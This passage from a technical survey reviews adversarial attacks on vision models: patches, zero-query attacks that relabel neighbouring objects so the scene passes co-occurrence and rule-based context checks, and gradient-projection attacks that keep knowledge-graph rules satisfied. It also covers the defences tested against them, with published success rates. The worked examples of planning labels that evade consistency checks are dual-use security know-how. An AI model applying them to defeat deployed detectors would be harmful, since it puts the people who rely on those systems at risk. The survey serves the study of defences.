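$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

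The normalised values add up to 1, so the extra loss reaches its minimum of −1 when all the sensitivity lies inside the box *B*. Saha and colleagues compared this penalty with several alternatives and made new patches for each model.

| Training method | Clean images | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Penalty on sensitivity outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
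| Narrow filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Training on attacked images | 70.5 | 50.5 |

The penalty removes nearly half of the damage and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Narrow filters, which prevent the later layers from combining neighbouring positions, make the patch harmless but lower accuracy by 17 points. Even under attack, the model with narrow filters is less accurate than the model with the penalty.

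Detecting the patch instead worked only until the attacker adapted. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognised 98% of their patches. When they added that network to the attack's objective, as ADC does with a different check, the network recognised fewer than 6%, and YOLOv2's accuracy was nearly as low as before (57.7 instead of 56.2).

Pasting objects into unrelated scenes doesn't have to cost as much as it did in 2019. When Gairola and colleagues trained detectors on pasted objects, they picked class *j* to go with the largest object in the picture, *a*, with probability proportional to

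$$\exp\left(\beta\,\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}\right)$$

With their setting of β = 3.5, a class that never appears with the object is about 33 times as likely to be chosen as one that always does. They combined this with a late round of training on generated scenes. The detector Co-DINO's average precision on COCO rose from 51.8 to 52.9 overall, and from 44.0 to 45.5 on images with atypical neighbours. The gap between typical and atypical images narrowed only from 9.2 to 8.5 points, so the detector still depends heavily on context. They did not test whether the training makes attacks harder.

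### Whether a detector should use more context or less

Li and colleagues argue instead that additional objects and overlapping regions give a defender more evidence to compare. Context also helps a detector with small or blurred objects, whose own pixels carry little information.

But the two recommendations apply to different parts of a system. The detector could classify each object mainly from its own pixels, and a separate check could then compare the results. This arrangement is preferable because a context check works best when the labels it compares are independent evidence about the scene. If the detector has already used the horse to classify the rider, an attack on the horse may also change the rider's label, and the two labels may agree because the attacker influenced both.

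A detector that used less context would therefore probably make the check more informative. It would also remove any advantage helpers get from context, but the victim-only attack and a patch on the object itself would still work. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested such a detector with the check. The evidence for limiting context is also narrow, since it comes from one older detector and an attack that works only through the surroundings.

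### Current detectors

Newer detectors still depend on context. When Zlotnikov and colleagues gave single objects new natural backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by 152% for D-FINE, 159% for YOLO26 and 184% for RF-DETR, but by only 90% for the older Deformable DETR.

A detector can depend on an object's surroundings without those surroundings being the easiest part to attack. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a detector to find an object when a neutral value replaces everything else. In 62% of cases, part of this set lay outside the object's bounding box. They then disturbed those pixels with simple changes such as blur or noise. For YOLOv11, disturbing the part inside the box removed the detection 7.8% of the time, against 3.3% for the part outside. The transformer-based RT-DETR almost never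 lost a detection either way. The successful changes outside the box covered a smaller area, so they may be harder to notice. An optimised perturbation would do better in both places than these crude single-step changes.

Attackers who know the whole model can do far more damage. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) optimised the perturbation to disrupt the detector's attention, without using the detector's output. One version spreads the attention of every detected object evenly over the image, so that all objects receive the same average context. With a perturbation budget of 8, this cut DETR's mean average precision from 42.1 to 0.97. Another version reverses the order of attention, so that the most relevant places count least, and it cut the score of DINO, a large model, from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. These detectors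 therefore need intact attention, but attention also carries information about the object itself, so the results don't isolate the role of context.

When an attacker has no access to the model, the choice of surrogate may matter more than the choice of helpers. Jayasundara and colleagues list five older attacks that used surrogates against the same DINO model. With a budget of 16, these attacks lowered its score from 56.8 to between 42 and 51. A surrogate similar in design to the target works much better. Perturbations that they computed on DETR lowered the score of a smaller version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2.

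*AdvSerial* (2026) reports a similar pattern for patches against pedestrian detectors. A patch made for YOLOv5 worked 87% of the time on YOLOv2, but patches made for YOLO models worked only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches made for Deformable DETR worked about 74% of the time on YOLO models, compared with 16% to 62% in the other direction.

Cai and colleagues used two convolutional surrogates, and in most tests their attack succeeded least often against DETR, a transformer. An attacker today could add a transformer to the surrogates, which might raise the success rate by more than the four points gained by choosing helpers well instead of at random. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of random and chosen helpers on current detectors, so it isn't known whether that gain has changed.

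## Zero-query attacks: a consistent false scene in a single attempt

The helper attack that Cai and colleagues built in 2021 faced no explicit context check, and the attacker could try another helper whenever an attempt failed. In their 2022 paper, the defender checks the list of detected labels, and the attacker submits only one altered image without seeing the system's output. Cai and colleagues call this a zero-query attack. Many real systems give outsiders no access to their output, and a defender who monitors traffic might notice a series of similar images.

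An attacker with a single attempt has to plan the whole false scene beforehand. This requires knowing which labels the defender will accept together and which of those labels the attacker can produce.

### The pairwise rule

The defender's check is the simple one based on a co-occurrence matrix. If *G*(*i*, *j*) is the matrix's count for classes *i* and *j*, a list of detected labels *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b<sub>n</sub>* passes if

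$$G(b_i,b_j)>\eta\quad\text{for every pair } i<j$$

In the basic version η is 0, so the check always accepts a pair that appeared together at least once in training. A higher η would also reject rare pairs, but it would cause more false alarms.

A list of labels fails if any two of them never appear together in training, so the rule gets stricter as the scene gets more crowded. Three objects form three pairs, but six form 15. On COCO, 15.5% of class pairs never appear together in training. If the pairs were independent, three different labels drawn at random would pass about 60% of the time, and six would pass about 8%.

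The rule has some gaps. It accepts any number of objects of one class, as long as two of them have appeared in the same training image, and it can't flag an object that the detector misses. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an attacker with several attempts tries to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector reports two boats and misses the cat and the person. The attack counts as a success because the dog became a boat and none of the detected objects clash.

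Cai and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. Correctly labelled training images always pass when η is 0, but a new photograph can contain a pair absent from the training images, and a detector's ordinary mistakes can also produce one.

### Planning the attack

The attacker's second tool is a success matrix *M*, which Cai and colleagues call the perturbation success probability matrix. The entry *M*(*i*, *j*) estimates the chance that an attack will make a detector label an object of class *i* as class *j*. The attacker measures these chances in advance by running many attacks on a surrogate. VOC has 380 possible changes from one class to another and COCO has 6,320, and the attacker has to repeat the measurements for every surrogate and every perturbation budget. This takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can reuse the matrix for any number of images.

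The attacker starts with a victim object and a target label, and lists every label that has appeared with the target label in training. For each other object in the picture, the attacker chooses the label from this list with the highest value in *M*. Any object that overlaps the victim by 0.3 or more gets the target label instead, because Cai and colleagues found that a different label made the attack on the victim less likely to work. The attacker then computes a single perturbation intended to produce all the new labels at once.

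### An example with three objects

Suppose a photograph shows a horse, a dog and a car, and the attacker wants the detector to label the horse as a boat. All the numbers in this example are invented. The co-occurrence matrix is:

| | Horse | Dog | Car | Boat | Bird | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 30 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Dog** | 12 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| **Car** | 9 | 15 | 90 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
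| **Boat** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 3 |
| **Bird** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| **Bus** | 2 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

If the attacker changes only the horse, the list becomes "boat, dog, car" and fails, because boats have never appeared with dogs or cars. The dog and the car need new labels too, and only boat, bird and bus have appeared with boats. The success matrix gives the chance of each change:

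| | To boat | To bird | To bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 0.60 | – | – |
| **Dog** | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **Car** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The easiest changes are dog to bird and car to bus, so the attacker plans the list "boat, bird, bus". Birds and buses each fit with boats, but they have never appeared together, so this list fails as well.

The attacker can avoid the clash by ruling out labels that don't fit after each choice. Once the attacker decides to turn the dog into a bird, "bus" is ruled out, and the best remaining label for the car is "boat". The list "boat, bird, boat" passes the check. If the three changes were independent, all of them would work 21% of the time (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50), compared with 34% for the plan that fails the check. The success rate is lower here because the labels that are easiest to produce don't fit together.

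### What the printed algorithm checks

The algorithm in Cai and colleagues' paper makes this mistake. It compares each helper's label with the target label but not with the other helpers' labels. It therefore guarantees a consistent plan only when there is one helper, although the paper describes the plans as consistent by construction. Their simpler variant, which picks each helper's label at random from those that have appeared with the target, has the same flaw.

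The flaw can't have affected the results much. With a perturbation budget of 50, 92.6% of the white-box attacks on VOC images both fooled the detector and passed the check, so clashes between helpers can have caused at most 7.4% of attempts to fail, or 15% on COCO. Either such clashes are rare, or the code compares all the pairs and the printed version leaves out that step. If the code has the flaw too, a corrected attack would probably do slightly better than the published one.

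### Joint success in one attempt

Cai and colleagues ran the main test on 500 VOC images with two to six objects each. They computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN for the white-box results, then tested the same perturbed images on three detectors unknown to the attacker. The detectors had been trained on COCO, and the researchers kept only labels in VOC's 20 classes, which shortens some of the label lists that the rule checks. The table gives joint success rates in per cent.

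| Attack | ε = 10: Faster R-CNN (white-box) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | ε = 50: Faster R-CNN (white-box) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 30.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| Victim only | 48.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 60.0 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 34.8 |
| Planned, without success matrix | 65.2 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 90.0 | 46.6 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
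| Planned, with success matrix | 70.6 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 92.6 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 56.8 |
| Two queries (three attempts) | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 77.6 | 48.0 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Five queries (six attempts) | 85.2 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The full plan more than doubles the white-box success rate compared with random labels at a budget of 10. It also helps against the unknown detectors, but about three in four attempts still fail. The attack succeeds more than half the time only with much larger budgets, and the perturbation is probably visible at a budget of 50.

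The success matrix adds about three percentage points on the unknown detectors at a budget of 10. The gain is small, but it appeared in all 15 comparisons across three detectors and five budgets. Part of it may come from keeping some neighbouring objects' labels unchanged. In one example, the plan turns a sofa into a bicycle and a chair into a person, but leaves a TV monitor unchanged because TV monitors already fit with bicycles. If the matrix gives high values for keeping an object's own label, using it will tend to leave such neighbours unchanged, while a random choice would usually change them.

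The attackers with queries first change only the victim, then relabel one more object after each failure. They know the co-occurrence matrix but not the success matrix. At a budget of 10, the single planned attempt does better than two of these attempts but worse than three on all three unknown detectors. At larger budgets, it does about as well as three. With six attempts, the attacker with queries succeeds 36% to 46% of the time even at a budget of 10. An attacker with both queries and a success matrix would presumably do better, but Cai and colleagues did not test that combination.

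The choice of surrogate matters more than the success matrix. Computing the perturbations on Libra R-CNN instead of Faster R-CNN lowered the rate on RetinaNet from 51.2% to 34.2% at a budget of 50, and from 23.2% to 14.8% at a budget of 10. With Libra R-CNN and a budget of 10, one planned attempt no longer beat two attempts with a query between them.

Planning helps less on COCO. At a budget of 10, the full plan succeeded on the unknown detectors 15.6% to 25.0% of the time, compared with 12.4% to 15.8% for random labels. On RetinaNet the difference was seven images out of 500.

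Cai and colleagues also saved the attacked VOC images as JPEGs at quality 95, which removes very little detail. They conclude that the attack is resilient, which is mostly true at large budgets, but at a budget of 10 the average rate on the unknown detectors fell from 26% to 17%, nearly as much as planning had added. The drop shows that small transferred perturbations are fragile, but compression isn't a reliable defence, because an attacker who expected it could include it in the optimisation.

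### Separating the check from the difficulty of transfer

The rise from 30.4% to 70.6% overstates the value of planning, because the attack with random labels is a poor baseline. It gives a random label to every object in the picture. In one example it turns three chairs into a dog, a bus and a bird, and the check detects the inconsistency. An attacker who knew nothing about context would have little reason to relabel the two chairs that aren't the victim. An attack that changes only the victim already has a white-box joint success rate of 48.2%. Compared with that attack, planning adds 22 points instead of 40.

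Cai and colleagues report only joint success, which is the rate of fooling the detector multiplied by the bypass rate. Planning could improve either factor, so even those 22 points don't measure how much the check hinders an attack. In the 2021 experiments, altering other objects seemed to make detectors easier to fool even without a check, although extra attempts may explain some of that.

The results at large budgets show roughly how many attacks the rule itself stops. As the budget grows from 10 to 50, the success rate of the planned attack on Faster R-CNN with VOC images rises from 71% to 93%, so at a budget of 50 the attacker can nearly always produce the planned labels. The attack with random labels stays between 30% and 37% even with more room to change pixels, so the rule is presumably what limits it. That would mean about two thirds of random scenes contain a forbidden pair. The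 victim-only attack levels off between 60% and 66%, which suggests that the rule stops about a third of attackers who ignore it. It stops at most 8% of those who plan around it with full knowledge and a budget of 30 or more.

Transfer is a much larger obstacle for the attacker who plans. With the same images, plans and rule, switching from Faster R-CNN to an unknown detector lowers joint success by 42 to 47 points at a budget of 10 and 31 to 41 points at a budget of 50.

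The check may still account for some of that loss, because a plan that changes three objects needs the changes to the helpers to transfer as well. If the horse becomes a boat on the unknown detector but the dog remains a dog, the attack has fooled the detector but the check catches it. Cai and colleagues could have shown how often this happens by reporting how many victims received the target label on each detector, whether or not the attack passed the check.

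A later experiment puts a clearer upper limit on how often the rule stops an attack. In *GLOW*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked the largest confidently detected object in each picture and used the same definition of joint success. On 500 VOC images, changing only the victim succeeded against Faster R-CNN 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the target label. The pairwise rule can therefore have stopped at most 7% of these attempts, though the attacker made no effort to satisfy it. The same attack succeeded only 29% to 42% of the time on DETR, when the attacker had no access to that detector.

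Bao and colleagues' rule was probably so lenient because its co-occurrence counts seem to come from COCO, whose training set is much larger than VOC's. A larger dataset includes more unusual pairs, so a rule that rejects only unseen pairs rejects fewer of them. This explanation also fits Cai and colleagues' results, where random labels reached 60% on COCO but stayed below 40% on VOC.

If the rule rarely blocks an attack, changing the neighbours can waste some of the perturbation budget. Bao and colleagues also attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLO together on the VOC images, with a budget of 30. The victim-only attack had a joint success rate of 67% to 82%, compared with 46% to 74% for the 2021 helper attack, which also relabels the neighbours.

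Transfer has become harder since 2022 for attackers who use older surrogates. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) computed the 2021 helper attack on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 and tried it on seven detectors. With ε set to 10, mean average precision fell by 89% for Faster R-CNN, 24% for DETR, 4% for YOLOX (a more modern YOLO model) and 0.7% for DINO. Winter and colleagues point out that ε limits each step of this attack, not the total change, so the perturbations may even have exceeded 10. Average precision doesn't measure joint success, but an attack that barely affects DINO's output gives a context check very little to detect.

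A better surrogate recovers some of the loss. Winter and colleagues also tested OSFD, a newer attack that distorts a detector's internal features. It lowered DINO's score by 15% when they computed it on Faster R-CNN, and by 40% when they used a detector with a smaller version of DINO's image network. OSFD doesn't aim for any particular label, so these results give little indication of how often an attacker could produce a chosen false scene on a detector like DINO.

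### When the defender uses a different model of context

In all of Cai and colleagues' tests, the attacker plans with the defender's co-occurrence matrix. They acknowledge that this is rarely realistic, since the two sides may have different data and label sets, and they suggest testing the effect of controlled differences. The chapter on this attack in Cai's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Attack, Protect, and Enhance Deep Networks*, has no section on such a test.

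The VOC and COCO matrices have a correlation of 0.90, but they can agree closely on common pairs and still disagree about rare ones, and the rule depends on which entries are zero. An attacker who plans with COCO might therefore choose a pair that a defender with only VOC has never seen. The attacker can reduce this risk by raising η in the planning step and using only common pairs, since a pair that appears hundreds of times in one collection of everyday photographs is unlikely to be missing from another. Giving every object the target label requires even less knowledge, because it works if the defender's training images include just one picture with two objects of that class.

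A different kind of check is more of a problem for these attacks than different data. Bao and colleagues combined the pairwise rule with a layout test, which compares the detected objects with every labelled image in the COCO training set. An object matches if the training image has an object with the same label and the overlap between their boxes is above 0.5. The scene passes if more than half of its objects match in any single training image.

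The test used COCO pictures, with a budget of 30 and three target labels per picture. The labels' similarity in meaning to the objects present ranged from very low to quite high. The table gives the range of joint success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (white-box): pairwise rule | Rule and layout test | DETR (black-box): pairwise rule | Rule and layout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 64–87 | 11–20 | 8–23 | 1–3 |
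| 2021 helper attack | 86–90 | 7–9 | 18–34 | 1–2 |
| Target label for every object | 89–91 | 18 | 21–38 | 1–3 |
| GLOW | 85–89 | 20–22 | 21–35 | 2–4 |

The helper attack does well against the pairwise rule but badly against the layout test. It does even worse on the layout test than the victim-only attack, because each relabelled neighbour is another object that may be in the wrong place for its new label. Relabelling neighbours to satisfy one context model can therefore make an attack easier to detect with another.

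The pairwise rule does poorly in this comparison. On COCO, an attacker who gives every object the same label beats both the helper attack and GLOW on both detectors, without using any statistics. For example, if the attack makes the detector label a person, a dog and a bench as refrigerators, the image passes because some training image contains two refrigerators.

The rates also depend on the target label. For labels far in meaning from the rest of the scene, the helper attack succeeds 86% of the time in the white-box setting under the pairwise rule, against 64% for the victim-only attack. For labels close in meaning, the difference is only three points. Planning is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who needs one particular, implausible label.

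To account for layout, GLOW searches the COCO training set for images that contain the target label in a similar position, matches their remaining boxes one to one with those in the attacked image, and copies the labels from the best match. The layout test uses the same training images, so attacker and defender again share one source of context. Even so, GLOW passes both tests in only about a fifth of white-box attempts.

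Bao and colleagues designed the layout test to compare attacks and don't report how many clean photographs pass it, so their results don't show whether it would be a strong defence. To pass, more than half of the objects in a picture have to match the labels and positions in a single training image, and many ordinary crowded scenes may fail. If only 30% of clean images passed, for example, the false positive rate would be 70%, and a defender could infer little from an image failing the test.

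Nobody seems to have tried a zero-query attack on a check that uses pixels, though Cai and colleagues propose it as future work. An ordinary list of labels could still fail against SCEME, which also tests each region's internal features. The grey-box version of ADC at least had a surrogate of SCEME to optimise against, but an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the check would have to hope that perturbations computed for the labels alone also produced ordinary features.

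## Written rules about which labels can be true together

The pairwise rule in the zero-query tests comes from counting labels in photographs, so a rare but genuine scene can break it. A person can also write rules that no photograph should break, such as "a cat is an animal". If a model labels an image "cat" but not "animal", an unusual scene can't be the reason. Either the model made an ordinary mistake or someone tampered with the image.

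Such rules need labels that overlap, such as "cat" and "animal". Object detectors usually assign one class to each box, so they don't output both labels for the same object. A multi-label classifier scores each label separately from 0 to 1 for the whole image, so any number of labels can score high at once.

### From a rule to a penalty

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn each rule into arithmetic. They treat a score as a degree of truth, multiply scores to express "and", and subtract a score from 1 to express "not". The rule "cat implies animal" fails only when the image shows a cat and doesn't show an animal, so its penalty is

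$$p(\text{cat})\times(1-p(\text{animal}))$$

Suppose an attacker makes a classifier label a motorbike as a cat. If the scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the attacker also raises "animal" to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

That alone doesn't get the attack past the check, because "animal" appears in other rules too. Melacci and colleagues illustrate their method with four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every image has at least one of the four labels. The table applies these rules to invented scores for the motorbike.

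| Image | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Cat is an animal | Motorbike is a vehicle | Vehicle is not an animal | At least one label | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.088 |
| Attacker swaps "motorbike" for "cat" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.913 |
| Attacker also raises "animal" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.000 | 0.905 |
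| Attacker also lowers "vehicle" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.136 |

Raising "animal" barely changes the total, because the image now seems to show a vehicle that is also an animal. The attacker has to change all four labels to bring the total close to the clean image's.

The check rejects an image if its total penalty exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects about 10% of clean validation images. They also add the penalty to the training loss, so the network learns to follow the rules on ordinary images, including unlabelled ones. This training doesn't enforce the rules on other inputs, so Melacci and colleagues expect the network's predictions on many adversarial examples to break them.

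An attacker can satisfy an "if" rule by making its condition false. One dataset used by Melacci and colleagues has seven kinds of animal and the rule "if a bird flies well, it is an albatross". An attacker who lowers the albatross score can still satisfy this rule by also lowering the score for "flies well". Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present. In their tests, the rule that requires one of the main classes has ten times the weight of the others.

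The rule that a vehicle is not an animal holds only for pictures of a single object, because a street scene can contain both a car and a dog. Few facts about whole scenes hold without exception, so most of the written rules in this research compare labels that describe the same object. A check based on those rules wouldn't flag a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing.

### Attackers who know the rules

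Melacci and colleagues tested the method on the animal dataset, which has 33 labels for species and features such as hooves, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. One attacker computed perturbations on a surrogate network and ignored the rules. The other had full knowledge of the network and added the rule penalty to the attack's objective. The table gives the percentage of images that the system handled correctly, for networks whose last convolutional layer was retrained. Rejecting an attacked image counts as correct, and rejecting a clean one counts as an error.

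| Dataset and use of the rules | Clean images | Transfer attack, rules ignored | White-box attack, rules known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals: none | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 |
| Animals: training only | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 |
| Animals: training and check | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100: none | 59.4 | 48.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100: training only | 60.0 | 51.6 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-100: training and check | 56.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |

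On the animal dataset, the check stops nearly every transfer attack, but the white-box attacker succeeds on 39% of images. That attacker knows the network's parameters as well as the rules, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how much knowing the rules alone helps.

Melacci and colleagues also tested APGD-CE, a standard white-box attack that doesn't use the rules. It succeeded on 33% of the animal images against the same network and check. On the four other networks they tested with the check, it did better than the attack that used the rules. Knowing the parameters therefore seems to matter more than knowing the rules. However, APGD-CE also has a more advanced optimiser. Melacci and colleagues didn't combine that optimiser with the rule penalty, but an attack that did would probably succeed more often than either.

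Results against a different white-box attack, APGD-T, show how much the choice of attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. APGD-T aims for one particular wrong label at a time. The network trained with the rules handled only 18.0% of the attack's images correctly without the check, but 97.3% with it.

The rules for CIFAR-100 help less because they only connect each class to its group. Melacci and colleagues found that their attacks often produced a wrong class along with its matching group, which breaks no rule. The richer rules about animals gave an attacker more to keep consistent. When Melacci and colleagues removed the rules about birds and mammals, the check caught fewer transfer attacks, but the white-box results showed no clear trend.

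They also compared the rule check with a defence that instead rejects images whose features are unlike the training data. For the animal network trained without rules, the two defences gave similar results against both attackers, but the feature-based defence raised fewer false alarms. It handled 98.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.7% for the rule check. The rule check did better when the network had also trained on the rules.

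Melacci and colleagues argue that many real attackers won't know the rules. But the rules state common knowledge, so an attacker who wants a false "cat" label can guess that the score for "animal" should be high and the score for "vehicle" low, even without knowing the exact list of rules or their weights.

### Traffic signs with separate models for shape and text

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses written rules to correct a label instead of rejecting the image. Its system, KEMLP, has a main network that classifies a traffic sign and several auxiliary models that recognise simpler features, such as shape, colour or text. The rules connect the outputs of these models to the final label.

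Some rules give a sufficient condition: if the text is "STOP", the sign is a stop sign. Others give a necessary condition: if the sign is a stop sign, its shape is an octagon. KEMLP adds up the weights of the rules that each possible answer satisfies:

$$P(o)\propto\exp\Big(b_o+w_*\mathbb{1}[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here *o* is the possible answer, *s*<sub>*</sub> is the main network's output, and *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* are the outputs of auxiliary models for sufficient and necessary conditions. Each indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights *w* and the bias *b*, and tends to give a larger weight to a model that stays accurate under attack.

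In an invented example, the main network has a weight of 1.5, the text rule 3 and the octagon rule 2, with no bias. Stickers make the main network miss a stop sign, but the other models still find the text and the octagon. The answer "stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 5. The answer "not a stop sign" breaks the text rule, but it agrees with the main network and can't break the octagon rule, so it scores 3.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a stop sign a probability of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or 82%, so KEMLP restores the right label.

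Now suppose an attack makes the main network label a speed limit sign, which has no "STOP" text and isn't an octagon, as a stop sign. "Stop sign" scores 4.5, because it agrees with the main network and doesn't break the text rule, while "not a stop sign" scores 5. KEMLP gives "stop sign" a probability of 38%, so it narrowly rejects the false label.

Gürel and colleagues tested 12 types of German traffic sign. The table gives percentage accuracy against attacks on the main network, for an ordinary network and for one trained on images attacked with a budget of 16.

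| System | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary network with KEMLP | 98.3 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Trained on attacked images | 84.5 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 19.6 |
| Trained on attacked images, with KEMLP | 94.7 | 91.6 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 32.6 |

KEMLP works well alongside training on attacked images. That training lowers the network's accuracy on clean signs by 15 points, and KEMLP restores ten of them. Against sticker attacks on stop signs, KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. All the percentages in the sticker test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests it used only about 40 images.

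The white-box attacks optimized against only the main network and ignored the auxiliary models, so they were not adaptive. Gürel and colleagues also ran transfer attacks computed on an imitation of the whole system, and report that KEMLP helped against those too. But they didn't test an attacker with full knowledge of every model. Such an attacker could change the sign's label and its apparent shape and text with one perturbation, much as ADC attacks a detector and SCEME together.

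The attacks seem to have degraded the auxiliary models' output, even though they did not target those models. When the attack budget rose from 16 to 32, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 10 points, while the complete system's fell by 23. If the auxiliary models' output had stayed the same, the complete system would probably have lost much less accuracy.

This matters for the mathematical argument behind KEMLP, which assumes that the models make independent errors once the true label is known and it is settled whether the image is under attack. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are *n* auxiliary models for sufficient conditions and *n* for necessary ones. Each gives the signal it should with probability *t* and a misleading one with probability *f*. If *t* is greater than *f*, Gürel and colleagues prove that

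$$\text{accuracy}\ge 1-e^{-2n(t-f)^2}$$

With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, one model of each kind guarantees 51% accuracy, and five of each guarantee 97%. The extra models help because they rarely all fail on the same image. An attacker who optimises one perturbation against all of them makes them fail together and may also push *t* below *f*, either of which would remove the guarantee.

Independence is more plausible for sticker attacks, which can change the apparent text of a stop sign but can hardly hide its octagonal outline.

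### Changing every label that the rules connect

Attackers can also use written rules. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) start with the labels an attacker wants to change and search for the other labels that must change with them.

Their search uses a knowledge graph, which connects each label to broader and narrower ones. They build most of it from WordNet, a public database of English words, so the attacker doesn't need the defender's training data. For VOC, the graph adds 15 broader labels, such as "vehicle", to the usual 20.

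Suppose a classifier finds a person and a bicycle in a photograph, along with the broader labels "organism", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". The attacker wants to hide the bicycle. The search moves up the graph and adds "wheeled vehicle" and then "vehicle" to the list of labels to remove, because no narrower label still supports them. "Person" and "organism" stay. If the photograph also showed a car, "vehicle" would still have support and could stay.

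The attacker then needs a perturbation that changes the labels on the list and leaves the others unchanged. The obvious method adds two losses, one for each aim. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and so partly cancel out. They think this happens because the classifier has learned which labels tend to appear together, which makes it hard to change one without changing the other.

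Their attack, GMLA, removes the conflict from each step. If *g* is the gradient of the loss for the labels that should stay, and ν is the sign of the gradient for the labels that should change, the update is

$$e=\varepsilon\,\frac{P\nu}{\|P\nu\|_\infty},\qquad P=I-\frac{gg^{\top}}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

Multiplying by *P* removes the part of the step that lies along *g*. For small steps, the remaining part barely changes the loss for the other labels. The division scales the step so that its largest pixel change equals the budget ε.

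Mahmood and Elhamifar compared GMLA with an attack that ignores all other labels and another that tries to keep them all fixed. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and a perturbation budget equivalent to about 2.6 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table gives success rates in per cent for changing one label in images from VOC and from NUS-WIDE, a larger collection of web photographs. "Consistent" is the rate at which an attack both changed the label and left the full set of labels obeying the graph.

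| Classifier and attack | VOC: label changed | VOC: consistent | NUS-WIDE: label changed | NUS-WIDE: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN: ignores other labels | 100.0 | 75.5 | 99.7 | 43.5 |
| ML-GCN: fixes other labels | 99.9 | 68.9 | 96.4 | 27.4 |
| ML-GCN: GMLA | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 95.8 |
| ASL: ignores other labels | 100.0 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| ASL: fixes other labels | 100.0 | 39.7 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
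| ASL: GMLA | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| ML-Decoder: ignores other labels | 99.7 | 66.2 | 98.8 | 56.4 |
| ML-Decoder: fixes other labels | 99.1 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| ML-Decoder: GMLA | 99.1 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

A check based on the graph would stop between a quarter and just over half of the attacks that ignore other labels, but at most 3% of the GMLA attacks on VOC and 11% on NUS-WIDE. The rules barely hinder this attacker, even when the perturbation is too small to notice.

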